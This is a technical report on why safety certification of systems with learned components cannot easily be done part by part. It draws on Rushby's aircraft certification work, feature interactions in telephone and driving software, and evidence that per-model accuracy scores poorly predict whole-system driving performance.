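# Limits of Compositional Certification for Systems Built from Learned Components

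## What does it mean to certify a system part by part?

Compositional certification means concluding that a system is acceptably safe from separate evidence about its parts and how they connect. The alternative, which aviation regulators use, is to examine the complete system every time. Engineers have wanted to certify systems part by part for decades, especially in fields such as avionics (the electronics and software on board aircraft), where programmers write each part to meet documented requirements. Many newer systems contain *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules, and it is much less clear that the method works for them.

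In a common design for a driving system, for example, three components run in a chain. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of the objects around the car, with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Perception is *upstream* of the other two, which take its outputs as inputs and are *downstream* of it. Any of the three can be a learned component, and perception usually is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that an autonomous vehicle needs a model of its world to calculate what to do, and that a machine-learned perception system builds this model. The safety of the rest of the car depends on the model's accuracy, and in their view nobody can yet give assurance of that accuracy.

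### Interfaces, contracts and certificates

An *interface* is the stated form of what passes between components, including data types, ranges and timing. The interface between perception and prediction might be a list of objects, sent ten times a second, each with a position in metres and a confidence between 0 and 1. A *specification* also defines which outputs are correct for each input. A program that sorts numbers has a short and complete specification, but nobody has one that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is largely why engineers train perception models on examples.

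A *contract* is what a component guarantees, together with what it assumes about other components and its surroundings. A perception component might guarantee to report every pedestrian within 50 metres in under a fifth of a second, assuming daylight and a clean lens. The contract can change while the interface stays the same. For example, a perception model that starts to miss children can still send a correctly formatted list of pedestrians ten times a second.

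David Parnas, an early theorist of modular software, saw this in 1971. *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016) argues that the connections between modules are the assumptions they make about each other, rather than, as usually thought, the calls, parameters and shared data that pass between them. An engineer can change one module alone only if the change violates none of those assumptions. Parnas also noticed that unwritten assumptions arise because good programmers use whatever information they have, for instance that a list happens to arrive in sorted order. Each such use ties two modules more tightly together.

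*Verification* means showing that a component does what its specification or contract requires. *Certification* is a judgement about harm. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes it as assurance to society that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk, and as scrutiny of an argument that links safety claims to evidence. A *safety case* is such an argument written out in full for a stated use. The argument must cover all operating conditions, including those in which parts of the system have failed. A component can therefore pass verification and still be unsuitable for a certified system. From public incident reports, Rushby concluded that essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

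*Revalidation* means gathering new evidence, after a change, that a component or system is still fit for use. The practical question behind everything that follows is how much revalidation a change requires.

### Why engineers want to approve parts separately

The oldest motive for certifying a system part by part is reuse. A supplier who sells the same braking controller to six manufacturers wants to argue its safety once. A manufacturer who buys similar components from several suppliers wants to write one argument about integration and fit each supplier's evidence into it. *Modular safety cases* serve this purpose. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a scheme in which a manufacturer builds its own case on its suppliers' cases.

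Updates are another reason to certify a system part by part, and this reason matters more for learned components than it did for aircraft. A company that finds its perception model weak on cyclists at dusk can collect more examples and retrain within weeks. If it must test the whole car again after each retraining, it has to either delay improvements or test less thoroughly. Revalidating only the perception model would let it avoid both.

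All of this assumes that the argument for joining the parts takes less work than an argument about the whole system and is no less safe. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, examined that assumption for aircraft software in a report for NASA, which is still the clearest account of what separate certification would require.

### Rushby's analysis

Regulators certify aircraft whole. The US regulator, the FAA (2012), defines a certifiable "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. An autopilot is none of these, so its software can be approved only as part of something larger, although there is some provision for carrying evidence about reusable software from one aircraft to another. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) asked whether a regulator could instead examine an on-board function and the rest of the aircraft separately, then combine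 the results.

Companies already build aircraft from separate components with interfaces between them, and they informally reuse certification arguments from one aircraft model to the next. This gave reason to hope that aircraft could be certified part by part. But engineers design interfaces for normal operation, while much of certification concerns failures, and a failing component may do damage somewhere other than at its interface.

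Rushby's example was Concorde. The normal interfaces between a tyre and the aircraft are mechanical, where the wheel bears the load on the runway, and thermal, where a hot tyre gives off heat inside the wheel bay after take-off. An engineer can derive requirements for strength, durability and water dispersal from these. On 25 July 2000, a Concorde with a valid certificate of airworthiness ran over a metal strip that another aircraft had dropped on the runway five minutes before. The strip cut a tyre, and a piece of the tyre struck a fuel tank in the wing. A large section of the tank's underside tore out from the inside, away from the point of impact, because the deforming skin and the moving fuel carried the energy across. The leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Rushby wrote only that a disintegrating tyre can penetrate the tanks. The actual mechanism was stranger and supports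 his point better, since it is hard to imagine a tyre specification that would have mentioned it. On an aircraft with its tanks elsewhere, the hazard might not exist, and an engineer can only find out by looking at the tyre and the aircraft together.

He called this argument compelling and concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. Restricting X to software does not make it feasible. A thrust reverser, for example, redirects a jet engine's exhaust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, and nobody can judge its control software without considering the reverser itself.

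A narrower aim remains, which is to establish whether regulators who have examined two pieces of software, each in the context of the aircraft, can conclude that the two may run together. This question was pressing because aircraft design was changing. Older aircraft gave each function its own computer, so a fault in the autopilot had few ways to reach anything else. Newer designs put many functions on shared computers and networks, which saves hardware and lets functions cooperate more closely but removes the physical separation between them.

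### Reasoning from assumptions

Computer scientists can certify a system part by part using *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They show that component A satisfies property p as long as its environment satisfies q, and that component B satisfies q as long as its environment satisfies p. They then connect the two, so that each becomes the other's environment, and conclude that the pair satisfies both properties.

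The reasoning is circular, and in its naive form it is wrong. Suppose components A and B each copy the other's output. Each outputs zero if the other does, but this doesn't prove that either outputs zero, because both could output one forever. In *Modular Certification*, a set of slides that extends the report, Rushby (2002) shows how to avoid this circularity by reasoning over time steps. If each component's output depends only on what the other did up to the previous step, then two components that start at zero stay at zero, by induction. He adopted a rule of this kind from the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan and checked its soundness with a theorem prover.

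A sound rule gives only verification, which shows that a component works when everything else works. Certification must also show that the component cannot go badly wrong when other things already have. The assumptions about a component that others rely on must therefore cover how it behaves after it has failed. Rushby proposed splitting every contract into a normal part and one or more abnormal parts.

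His example is an engine controller and a thrust reverser. Two of the hazards are reverse thrust in flight, which involves the reverser and the aircraft, and movement of the reverser's doors while thrust is above flight idle (the engine's low in-flight setting), which involves the reverser and the engine controller. In normal operation, the controller guarantees a correct and recent thrust reading, and the reverser relies on it to decide whether the doors may move.

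If the reading stops or arrives corrupted, the reverser's software has to detect this by checking the integrity and age of the data, then do something safe, such as leaving the doors where they are. This safe response is its abnormal guarantee. It is less useful than the normal one, since the pilots may lose reverse thrust on landing, but it does not depend on the controller's software. Even in the worst case, it still assumes that the engine itself stays under control. Whoever certifies the engine controller has to establish that anyway, perhaps with a mechanical backup that takes over or shuts the engine down when the software fails.

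According to the slides, there are only three kinds of ways one component can endanger another. All three have counterparts in a car.

| Kind of failure | Engine controller and thrust reverser | Driving system | What controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: a neighbour computes with bad data | The reverser acts on a false thrust reading | The planner acts on an object list with a cyclist missing | Abnormal assumptions and guarantees |
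| Interface: harm travels outside the stated interface | The controller's software overwrites the reverser's memory | Perception uses so much processor time that planning misses its deadline | Partitioning |
| Function: the thing a component controls goes wrong | The engine runs out of control | The planner follows a truck so closely that it blocks the camera | Safe function of the component responsible |

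### Partitioning and the three proofs

*Partitioning* means architecture that stops a faulty component from disturbing another's memory, timing or communications. The protection has to come from outside the components, because a failed program cannot be relied on to leave other programs' data alone. On a single processor, the operating system and hardware enforce it by limiting which memory each component can access and how long it can run. On a network, separate guardian circuits stop a faulty computer from transmitting outside its allotted time slot. Rushby's benchmark in *Partitioning and Protection* is that a shared system should contain faults as well as an ideal one in which every partition has its own processor and dedicated lines.

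The same slides reproduce definitions of two kinds of protection. Component A is *strictly* protected from component B if nothing B does affects A's operation, and *safely* protected if nothing B does affects A's safety properties. A planner can never be strictly protected from perception, since its job is to respond to perception. The most it can have is safe protection, and partitioning alone does not provide that. Even with good partitioning, a faulty component can still send wrong data or do its own job badly.

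For those remaining cases, the 2001 report requires proof of three properties. *Safe function* means the component performs its own function safely under every combination of internal faults and neighbours' failures that its contract allows for. *True guarantees* means it always delivers at least one of its guarantees, normal or abnormal, under the same combinations. *Controlled failure* means a fault in one component does not cause a worse fault in another.

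Controlled failure can be defined using numbered levels of guarantee, with 0 for normal and higher numbers for progressively weaker guarantees. Internal faults are graded by severity on the same scale. Each component must then be shown to satisfy a rule: if its own faults are no worse than level *i* and all its neighbours deliver level *i* or better, it also delivers level *i* or better. Suppose the engine controller suffers a level 1 fault and drops to its level 1 guarantee. The reverser, which relies on the controller, may then drop to level 1 as well. The controller now has a level 1 fault and a level 1 neighbour, so the rule keeps it at level 1. Without the rule, the reverser's drop could push the controller to level 2, which could push the reverser lower still, and so on until both reached their weakest guarantees. Rushby called this cascade the domino effect.

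Some of the resulting design advice is counterintuitive, such as not requiring a receiver to acknowledge each message. Acknowledgements seem to make the link between two components more reliable, but a sender can end up waiting for one from a receiver that has died, so a failure downstream spreads upstream. Rushby preferred a weak guarantee, such as a buffer that only sometimes holds recent data, and a receiver built to cope when it does not.

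The report states that the method is practical only if components lack strong or complex dependencies on each other. The 2002 slides are stricter, and say that in the worst case each aircraft function must stay safe with no guarantees from the software of the others. A thrust reverser can meet this requirement by doing nothing, but a planner in moving traffic has no safe default without perception, only less dangerous ones, such as braking to a halt in its lane. The reverser's data checks would not help the planner much either. They can catch the stale or corrupt data that a dead sensor or garbled message produces, but when a learned perception model overlooks a cyclist, its list of objects still arrives on time and in the right format, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

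### Pathways, behaviour, and "all the time"

Ten years later, Rushby's *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) put the difficulty more simply by saying that system failures mostly come from interactions nobody anticipated. Some involve an unanticipated *pathway*, as when one program corrupts another's memory. Others involve unanticipated *behaviour along a known pathway*, where the data travels as the designers intended but its content causes harm. Partitioning deals with unforeseen pathways, and by 2011 engineers could buy good partitioning off the shelf. Contracts deal with unforeseen behaviour, but the tools for them were much weaker. The overlooked cyclist is an example of this second kind, and an incident mentioned in Rushby's other 2011 paper seems to be another. False signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats on the front of the wing, which provide extra lift, to retract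 during take-off.

He also observed that engineers are already quite good at predicting a system's behavior from its components "most of the time". That is enough for many properties. People tolerate a laptop that occasionally freezes, but not one that occasionally catches fire. Composition succeeds far more often with properties that only need to hold most of the time than with properties that must hold "all the time", such as safety.

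In aviation, "all the time" means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Rushby repeats a derivation of this figure, which assumes a hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are a hundred such failures to prevent. If none of them is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even the target for a single part therefore depends on a count across the whole aircraft, and a supplier could not have worked it out from the part alone. The average accuracy of a car's perception model is a "most of the time" figure, and it cannot be converted into an "all the time" requirement such as never steering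 into a pedestrian.

The contracts are also hard to write. Rushby noted that if two teams build components without knowing about each other's work, it takes luck or "unusual prescience" for the assumptions of one component to match the guarantees of the other. One remedy is to calculate the weakest assumptions under which a component still works, which researchers have since attempted for neural networks.

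### Four conditions for revalidating one module alone

Ideally, a system whose components are updated would have a property that Rushby calls *monotonicity*, meaning that replacing a component with a superior one never makes the system worse. A new component is superior in this sense only if it has all the properties of the old one and more. A retrained model with a higher average score is not necessarily superior, since it may fail on some cases that the old model got right.

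Engineers can replace one module, recheck only that module, and keep the rest of the safety case unchanged when the following four conditions hold. This report draws the conditions from the literature, since no standard or paper lists them all together.

1. All the module's effects on the rest of the system pass through its stated interface.
2. The contract states everything that neighbouring components rely on, including how the module behaves when it fails.
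3. Engineers can show that the updated module meets that contract.
4. Where safety rests on redundancy, the redundant components still fail independently enough.

Suppose the original safety case was sound and only the perception model has changed. Conditions 1 and 2 ensure that the old evidence about prediction and planning depended on nothing in perception except its contract. Condition 3 ensures that the contract still holds, so that evidence still counts. The remaining claims concern two components jointly, most obviously redundancy, which is why condition 4 is needed. If a condition is breached, the updated car may still be safe, but the old evidence no longer covers it, and someone has to look beyond the part that changed.

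Condition 1 requires more than partitioned memory. Rushby, in *Compositional Certification*, warns that software components also interact through the physical system they control, and cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose physical behaviour differed from that of Ariane 4. A car has many such pathways because it runs in a *closed loop*, meaning that its actions affect what it observes next. If a new perception model makes the planner brake later, the car arrives at the next junction at a different speed, and the camera records a different scene.

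Condition 2 is Parnas's point about assumptions, and it is harder to meet when neighbouring components are learned. Parnas wanted designers to withhold information that programmers should not use. A prediction model trained on the outputs of a perception model has access to every regularity in them, including ones that no engineer has noticed, such as a tendency to place distant cars slightly too close. The prediction model may depend on that tendency even though it is not written into any contract.

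The missing specification is also a problem for condition 3. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, and that they should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, with other software checking or guarding them while they run. They concede that for perception the guard may also have to be a learned model. The contract then depends on two models, so it matters a good deal whether they make the same mistakes, such as missing the same cyclist.

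That is the subject of condition 4, and it can fail even in very simple hardware. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby analysed a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and a checker shuts the pair down if their answers differ. He used an automated search for counterexamples to find the design's assumptions. One assumption, which was expected, was that two faulty processors will not produce the same wrong answer. Another was that the component that distributes the input never sends the same bad value to both processors. If it does, two healthy processors agree on a wrong answer and the checker passes it on.

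Retraining can have the same effect on a car that detects pedestrians separately by camera and by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Suppose the developers improve the camera model by training it on the lidar model's labels. The camera model may score better and fully meet its own contract, but begin to miss the same pedestrians that the lidar model misses, even though it was included to detect them.

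## Why do software features that work alone misbehave together?

Programmers broke the first two of these conditions long before cars contained learned components. The best-known cases come from the telephone network, where separately written functions worked alone but misbehaved when a customer had several of them. Engineers call this the *feature interaction problem*. A *feature* is an addition to a basic service with its own purpose, such as voice mail. A *feature interaction* is behaviour that appears only when separately developed features run together.

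### Two answers to a busy line

Zave (1999) explains in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that telephone features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches. By the early 1990s, the networks combined equipment and features from many companies, and developers could no longer foresee how they would behave together, according to Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*.

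The standard example is call waiting combined with call forwarding. Suppose Nancy is talking to Greg when John calls. With call waiting alone, John hears ringing, and Nancy hears a short tone and can put Greg on hold. With call forwarding alone, set to act when her line is busy, John's call goes to a colleague. If Nancy has both features, the result depends on which one the switch runs first. Call waiting keeps the switch from treating her line as busy, so if it runs first, the call is never forwarded. If forwarding runs first, John's call goes to the colleague before Nancy hears the tone.

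Condition 2 fails here. Each feature assumes that it alone handles calls to a busy line, and neither description includes that assumption. Someone has to decide which feature takes precedence, and the decision can vary even within one product. In *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting*, a manual page for an office telephone switch, the rule depends on the handset. When a phone is busy and another call is waiting, the switch forwards calls to the operator if the phone is an analogue model, but not if it is the manufacturer's own model with a call waiting key.

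Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, counted the documented interactions between eight common features, including emergency calls. The documentation specified 37 interactions, spread across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. The count covers only interactions that engineers had already found and written down.

An interaction can also defeat a feature's purpose. In one of Zave's examples, Bob has an automatic holiday reply and writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his email address. When Alice's message reaches Bob's real address, the holiday reply goes out from that address, so Alice learns who he is. This is another case of condition 2, because the remailer protects Bob only if nothing replies from the address it hides.

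### Shared text and shared air

Kästner and colleagues give an example with two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report. The other replaces the characters ":]" with a smiley image. The weather tag ends in those two characters, so if the smiley plugin runs first, it leaves "[:weather" followed by a smiley, and the weather plugin no longer finds its tag. Both plugins work if the weather plugin runs first.

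Condition 1 holds because the plugins interact only through the stated interface, the text of the post. Condition 2 fails because the weather plugin relies on its tag arriving intact. What its developer should have written instead is unclear. If both plugins required the unmodified post, nobody could use them together. If each had to accept any change another plugin might make, neither developer could promise anything about the user's post.

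Condition 1 fails once the components share a physical space. Kästner and colleagues quote the requirements researcher Michael Jackson on this: "the physical world has no compositionality." Suppose a house has separate controllers for the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows. The controllers send each other no messages, but the fan moves warm air from the heater towards an open window, and the heater then has to work harder. To describe fully how each controller affects the room's temperature, an engineer would need to account for the layout of the house, the physics of moving air and the behaviour of the other two controllers, which means analysing the whole house.

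### How many features does it take?

Engineers could also test features in combination. Twenty optional features form 190 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but they form 1,048,576 possible subsets. At one minute per subset, testing them all once would take about two years. Each time one feature changed, engineers would have to retest 19 pairs or 524,288 subsets. So it matters a great deal whether harmful interactions usually need only two features.

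The most direct count of interaction faults comes from Drupal, a modular system for building websites. In *Variability Testing in the Wild*, Sánchez, Segura and colleagues modelled 47 of its modules, which allow more than two billion valid configurations, and collected two years of bug reports. They searched for reports on one module that named another, then read the 434 matches by hand. Of 3,392 faults in one version, 160 came from interactions. Of these, 132 needed two modules to trigger them, 25 needed three, and three needed four.

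Pairs therefore account for 82.5%, but this figure is uncertain. The search could not find an interaction if nobody had named the second module, and users are probably less likely to work out the cause when three or four modules are involved. Such counts may also be too high. Garvin and Cohen (2011), in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, examined the code behind hundreds of faults in two open-source systems. Of the 28 that looked like interaction faults, only three were. Testers could have found the other 25 without trying combinations, although varying the configuration made them easier to expose.

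A second line of research counts the conditions needed to trigger a failure instead of counting features. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, combined several such studies and added 329 error reports from a NASA data system. Among recalled medical devices, 109 of 342 records had enough detail to analyse, and testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws in those records. That 97% includes flaws triggered by a single setting, so not all of them were interactions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions. No failure in any of the studies needed more than six conditions.

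Engineers can use this because one test covers many pairs at once. *How Low Can We Go?* (2025), on minimizing such test sets, gives a three-feature example where four configurations cover every pair of on and off settings, while exhaustive testing would take eight. The reduction grows quickly with size. For 20 inputs with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimated that covering every combination of four values would take about 20,000 tests, compared with 10²⁰ for exhaustive testing. But the four configurations in the three-feature example never switch on all three features together, so they would miss a failure that needs all three. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore warns in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that covering pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six.

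Kuhn and colleagues say the method works best when inputs take a few distinct values and the order of events does not matter. A car in traffic has continuous speeds and distances, and the order of events matters a lot. They also cite a test of planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where testing pairs of values found over 80% of two classes of planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

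### Searching for conflicts between driver-assistance features

Researchers who study driving systems have moved from covering combinations to searching for harmful ones. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, worked with the automotive supplier IEE on two versions of a system with four features. Cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead, sign recognition obeys traffic signs, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking brakes for other objects. All four can command the brakes and the throttle. An integration component decides which command to carry out, and IEE's engineers had already written two alternative sets of rules for the conflicts they knew about.

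The researchers ran the system in a physics-based simulator. Each test fixed the starting positions and speeds of the car, a leading car and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. A search program paired each branch in the integration component with each safety requirement, and scored every test from 3 down to 0 for each pair. A score above 2 meant that the test had not reached the branch. Between 1 and 2, the test had reached it, but the component had not replaced a feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking. Between 0 and 1, the component had made such a replacement without causing a violation, and 0 meant a violation. The program then combined and altered the most promising tests to create new ones, and repeated the process.

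The researchers counted a failure as an interaction only if the full system broke a requirement that the responsible feature met when it ran alone in the same scenario. After 12 hours, their search had found an average of 5.9 such failures in one version and 7.2 in the other, over 20 runs. A search that aimed only at branches and requirement violations found 2.1 and 2.8. One that aimed only to execute every branch did so, but found 0.4 and 1.8. An engineer could therefore have reported complete branch coverage of the integration code and missed most of these failures.

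The paper states that IEE's engineers reviewed only four of the failures, chosen at random. They confirmed that these were real and previously unknown, and saw ways to repair all four in the integration component. The search stopped finding new failures after about ten hours, but others may have remained. Condition 2 fails here because pedestrian protection can prevent a collision only if its braking command reaches the brakes, and the integration component did not guarantee this.

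The same group later studied how to repair such failures automatically, in Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems*. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) moves from features inside one car to separate self-driving vehicles that meet on the road, where there is no common integration component to repair. In *MoDitector* (2025), researchers disturbed the outputs of single driving modules. Ordinary disturbances caused few failures of the whole system, and moderate ones produced a failure rate of at most 17%. Tests of individual parts can therefore miss crashes caused by features interacting, and can also reveal errors that have little effect on the car.

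### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a priority rule. Zave describes a scheme for telephone features that handle busy lines. Each feature has an action, a condition and a priority, and the switch applies only the highest-priority action whose condition is met. A developer can add a new feature without rewriting the old ones. The features still interact, since one suppresses another, but the designers intend this, and Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad. However, customers lose a function they paid for whenever another feature outranks it. Fixed priorities also suit some conflicts poorly. When a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead speeds through, whether sign recognition should outrank cruise control depends on whether the car can still stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather and the car behind.

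Run-time arbitration makes that judgement while the system is running. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a car that always takes the lowest speed proposed by any of its features. Engineers don't have to foresee the particular conflict, but they do have to know that lower is safer, and this knowledge does not transfer to steering. Even for speed there are exceptions, such as on a motorway with a truck close behind. Chu (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, objects that most such schemes disable every feature except one, even when several serve important requirements. Chu instead relaxes the requirements temporarily so that each feature still achieves part of its aim, but engineers must first write the requirements in a formal logic of signals over time.

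Restricted architectures prevent some interactions. Android keeps apps out of each other's files and makes them communicate through channels that the operating system controls. This partitioning supports condition 1, but only inside the computer. It also limits how features can work together. People usually want some cooperation between their features, and each permitted channel lets some interactions back in.

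Testing chosen combinations of features requires the least work from designers, but it must be repeated after every update. It can also mislead a team that only adds features in its tests. *Variability bugs in highly configurable systems* examines bugs in four real systems, reports that many appeared when a feature was switched off, and recommends testing configurations with one feature disabled.

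### Are learned models a harder case of the same problem?

Kästner and colleagues see composing learned models as an extreme version of a problem engineers have coped with for decades, so the old remedies should help. They accept that learned models lack specifications, but think conventional engineers rarely had good ones either. Most specifications are informal, many are incomplete, and some are knowingly wrong. Engineers usually manage anyway by dividing complex systems into parts, because nobody can think about the whole at once, and dealing with the surprises when they assemble the parts.

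Some of the methods telephone engineers use to handle conflicts between features clearly carry over to systems built from learned models. These models seldom touch each other's internal state, so they are already fairly well isolated, and many systems have a *fusion* step that combines their outputs and can serve as an arbiter. The conflicts also follow a familiar pattern. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea of feature interaction to AI agents whose tools are safe individually. *SkillFusion* (2026) sorts clashes between separately written instructions for such agents into hard conflicts, soft conflicts and redundancy before merging the instructions.

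The comparison with learned models is weaker when it comes to repair. When the two blog plugins conflict, their developers can write down the missing assumption and agree on who should change what. Kästner and colleagues concede that engineers of conventional software can in principle write a specification when one is needed, but that nobody can do this for a learned model. They also note that correcting a conventional component at worst exposes faults that already existed elsewhere, which is not true of learned models.

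Their most hopeful suggestion is to let a model learn how to resolve conflicts, as the final component of an image-captioning system may do when it learns to give less weight to certain outputs from the others. That could work well on average. But the resolution rules would exist only as learned parameters, which makes condition 2 harder to meet. A learned arbiter would also lack the readable branches that the 2018 search relied on as targets for its test program.

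The claim that engineers must decompose anyway is also somewhat weaker for learned systems. Learning algorithms do not share the human limit on complexity, and some developers train a single model to go from camera image to steering angle. Kästner and colleagues accept that decomposing a learned system is a design choice, made to reuse models and build in human knowledge. The human limit still applies to certification, however, because a person has to follow the safety argument. Composition that works "most of the time" is good enough for blog plugins, but Rushby found that standard insufficient for safety.

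In the telephone, blog and house examples, engineers could check each feature against its own description. Condition 3 held, so they knew to look for the fault in the combination. With a learned model that has no specification, engineers cannot clearly tell a bad component from a bad combination.

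## Do good scores for each learned component add up to a good system?

Kästner and colleagues compare two systems, each with three components, to explain the problems a missing specification causes. One system calculates income tax. Its first component works out a person's adjusted gross income, the second works out the deductions, and the third writes the tax return. Tax law determines the correct answer for every valid input, so each output is either right or wrong, and nobody would accept a program that got the tax right for only 98% of people. If every component is correct, the tax return is correct too, and if the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income component.

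The other system, which they take from a 2017 paper by Nushi and colleagues, writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects it finds, each with a confidence score. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns the list into 500 plausible sentences. A ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one. The interfaces are as clear as those in the tax program, but the system captioned one photograph of a cake "A blender sitting on top of a cake".

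The detector reported a blender that wasn't there, with fairly low confidence. Given the word "blender", the language model produced an odd sentence but placed it only 108th out of 500. The ranker chose that sentence anyway, though none of the top sentences was much good. No contract specifies how well the ranker must handle an object that isn't there, so nobody can say which component failed.

Without a specification, developers measure accuracy, which is the share of test cases where the model's output matches a human label. Whether a score is good depends on the task, so developers might be pleased with 30% on a very hard problem and disappointed with 99% on another. Accuracy also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong, and the performance of the whole system depends on that.

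### Two models at 95%

Suppose a perception model is right in 95% of cases, and a prediction model is right in 95% of cases when given the correct list of objects. If the perception model's output feeds the prediction model, multiplying the scores gives an estimate that the chain is right in 90.25% of cases. This estimate assumes that the two models' errors are independent and that the prediction model is never right when given a wrong list.

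| Where the two models' errors fall | Prediction always fails on a wrong list | Prediction always recovers from a wrong list |
|---|---|---|
| On different cases | 90% | 95% |
| Independently | 90.25% | 95.25% |
| On the same cases | 95% | 100% |

The 100% figure requires errors that cancel. For example, perception might place distant trucks slightly too far away, while the prediction model places them slightly too near. Errors are unlikely to cancel in every case, but the two scores do not rule it out.

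If developers retrain the perception model and it reaches 96%, the chain is right in 91% to 99% of cases. The lower bound rises because the two models' errors now cover at most 9% of cases. The upper bound falls because prediction fails on 5% of correct lists but perception now supplies a wrong list in only 4% of cases, so in at least 1% of cases the list is right and the prediction is wrong. In general, if perception has error rate *u* and prediction has error rate *d* on correct lists, the chain's accuracy lies between 1 − (*u* + *d*) and 1 − max(0, *d* − *u*).

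After the update, the chain could be up to nine percentage points better or nine points worse, so the component scores do not determine even whether it improves. Experiments with real models have produced losses of this kind.

Developers would need to know how well prediction works on lists that contain errors, but they seldom measure this. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks usually test prediction models alone, on inputs cleaned of the noise and errors of real perception.

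### How real systems combine models

Not every system is a chain. For *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024), Sens, Knopp and colleagues collected 2,928 open-source systems that use machine learning and classified a random sample of 160. They then studied the code of the 26 applications in the sample that used models to do something for an end user. Of these, 23 contained more than one model, and half contained more than five. They found four ways of combining models, and eight applications used several of them.

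| Pattern | Applications | Example | What separate scores leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 15 | A robot can run any one of several navigation models | Whether the rest of the system works equally well with each |
| Independent | 7 | An image tool uses separate models for unrelated jobs | Little, unless the models share resources or surroundings |
| Sequential | 7 | A home robot's obstacle detector feeds its navigation model | Where errors overlap, and whether the later model recovers |
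| Joining | 2 | A video tool merges picture captions with a speech transcript | Whether the models fail on the same inputs |

The sample is small and consists of Python projects on GitHub, many of them prototypes, so it is weak evidence about how carmakers work. It does show that developers often join models casually. Sens and colleagues found no systematic method, and one application chose between models with a run of 19 if-statements. Only a third of the 2,928 systems contained any unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. About 41% of the systems loaded ready-trained models from public collections, and the people who trained those models could not have known what they would be connected to.

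Driving systems can contain many more interacting models. In 2020, Peng and colleagues published a case study of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Kästner and colleagues reproduce the study's diagram and count 18 models. Sens and colleagues cite the same study for perception systems with up to 28 interacting models and hand-written rules as safeguards. If 18 models, each 95% accurate on correct inputs, ran in a single chain, the chain could be right in 10% to 100% of cases. It would be right in about 40% if errors were independent and later models never corrected earlier errors. These figures are not estimates for Apollo, which is not a single chain and includes fusion steps.

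### From recorded drives to simulated driving

Self-driving car researchers have checked how well a model's scores on recorded data predict how well it drives. They first tested each model *open-loop*, on recorded drives, where the model's actions don't affect its later inputs. They then had each model drive a simulated car in a closed loop, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

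In an early example, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer directly from camera images. Each network was a complete steering system rather than a component, so the study tests only how well scores on recorded drives predict actual driving. The researchers measured each network's steering error on an expert program's recorded drives, then counted how many of 25 trips it completed in a simulated town that was not in its training data. Among the better half of the results, the correlation between mean squared error and success was only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed on every trip, usually at a turn, while the other completed most of its trips. Similar average errors can hide such a difference because a brief, large mistake at a turn hardly changes the average but can end the trip.

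The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test recordings included views from two side cameras. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that test data should include situations where the car has strayed from the expert's path, because a car that makes small mistakes will end up in them.

Later planners show a more extreme version of this problem. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic, can match the best planners on a popular set of recordings. In tests reported in *WorldOcc* (2026), a planner called Ego-MLP scored close to the best on recordings, but its driving deteriorated more than any other planner's when the simulator generated new movements for the surrounding traffic instead of replaying the recorded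 ones.

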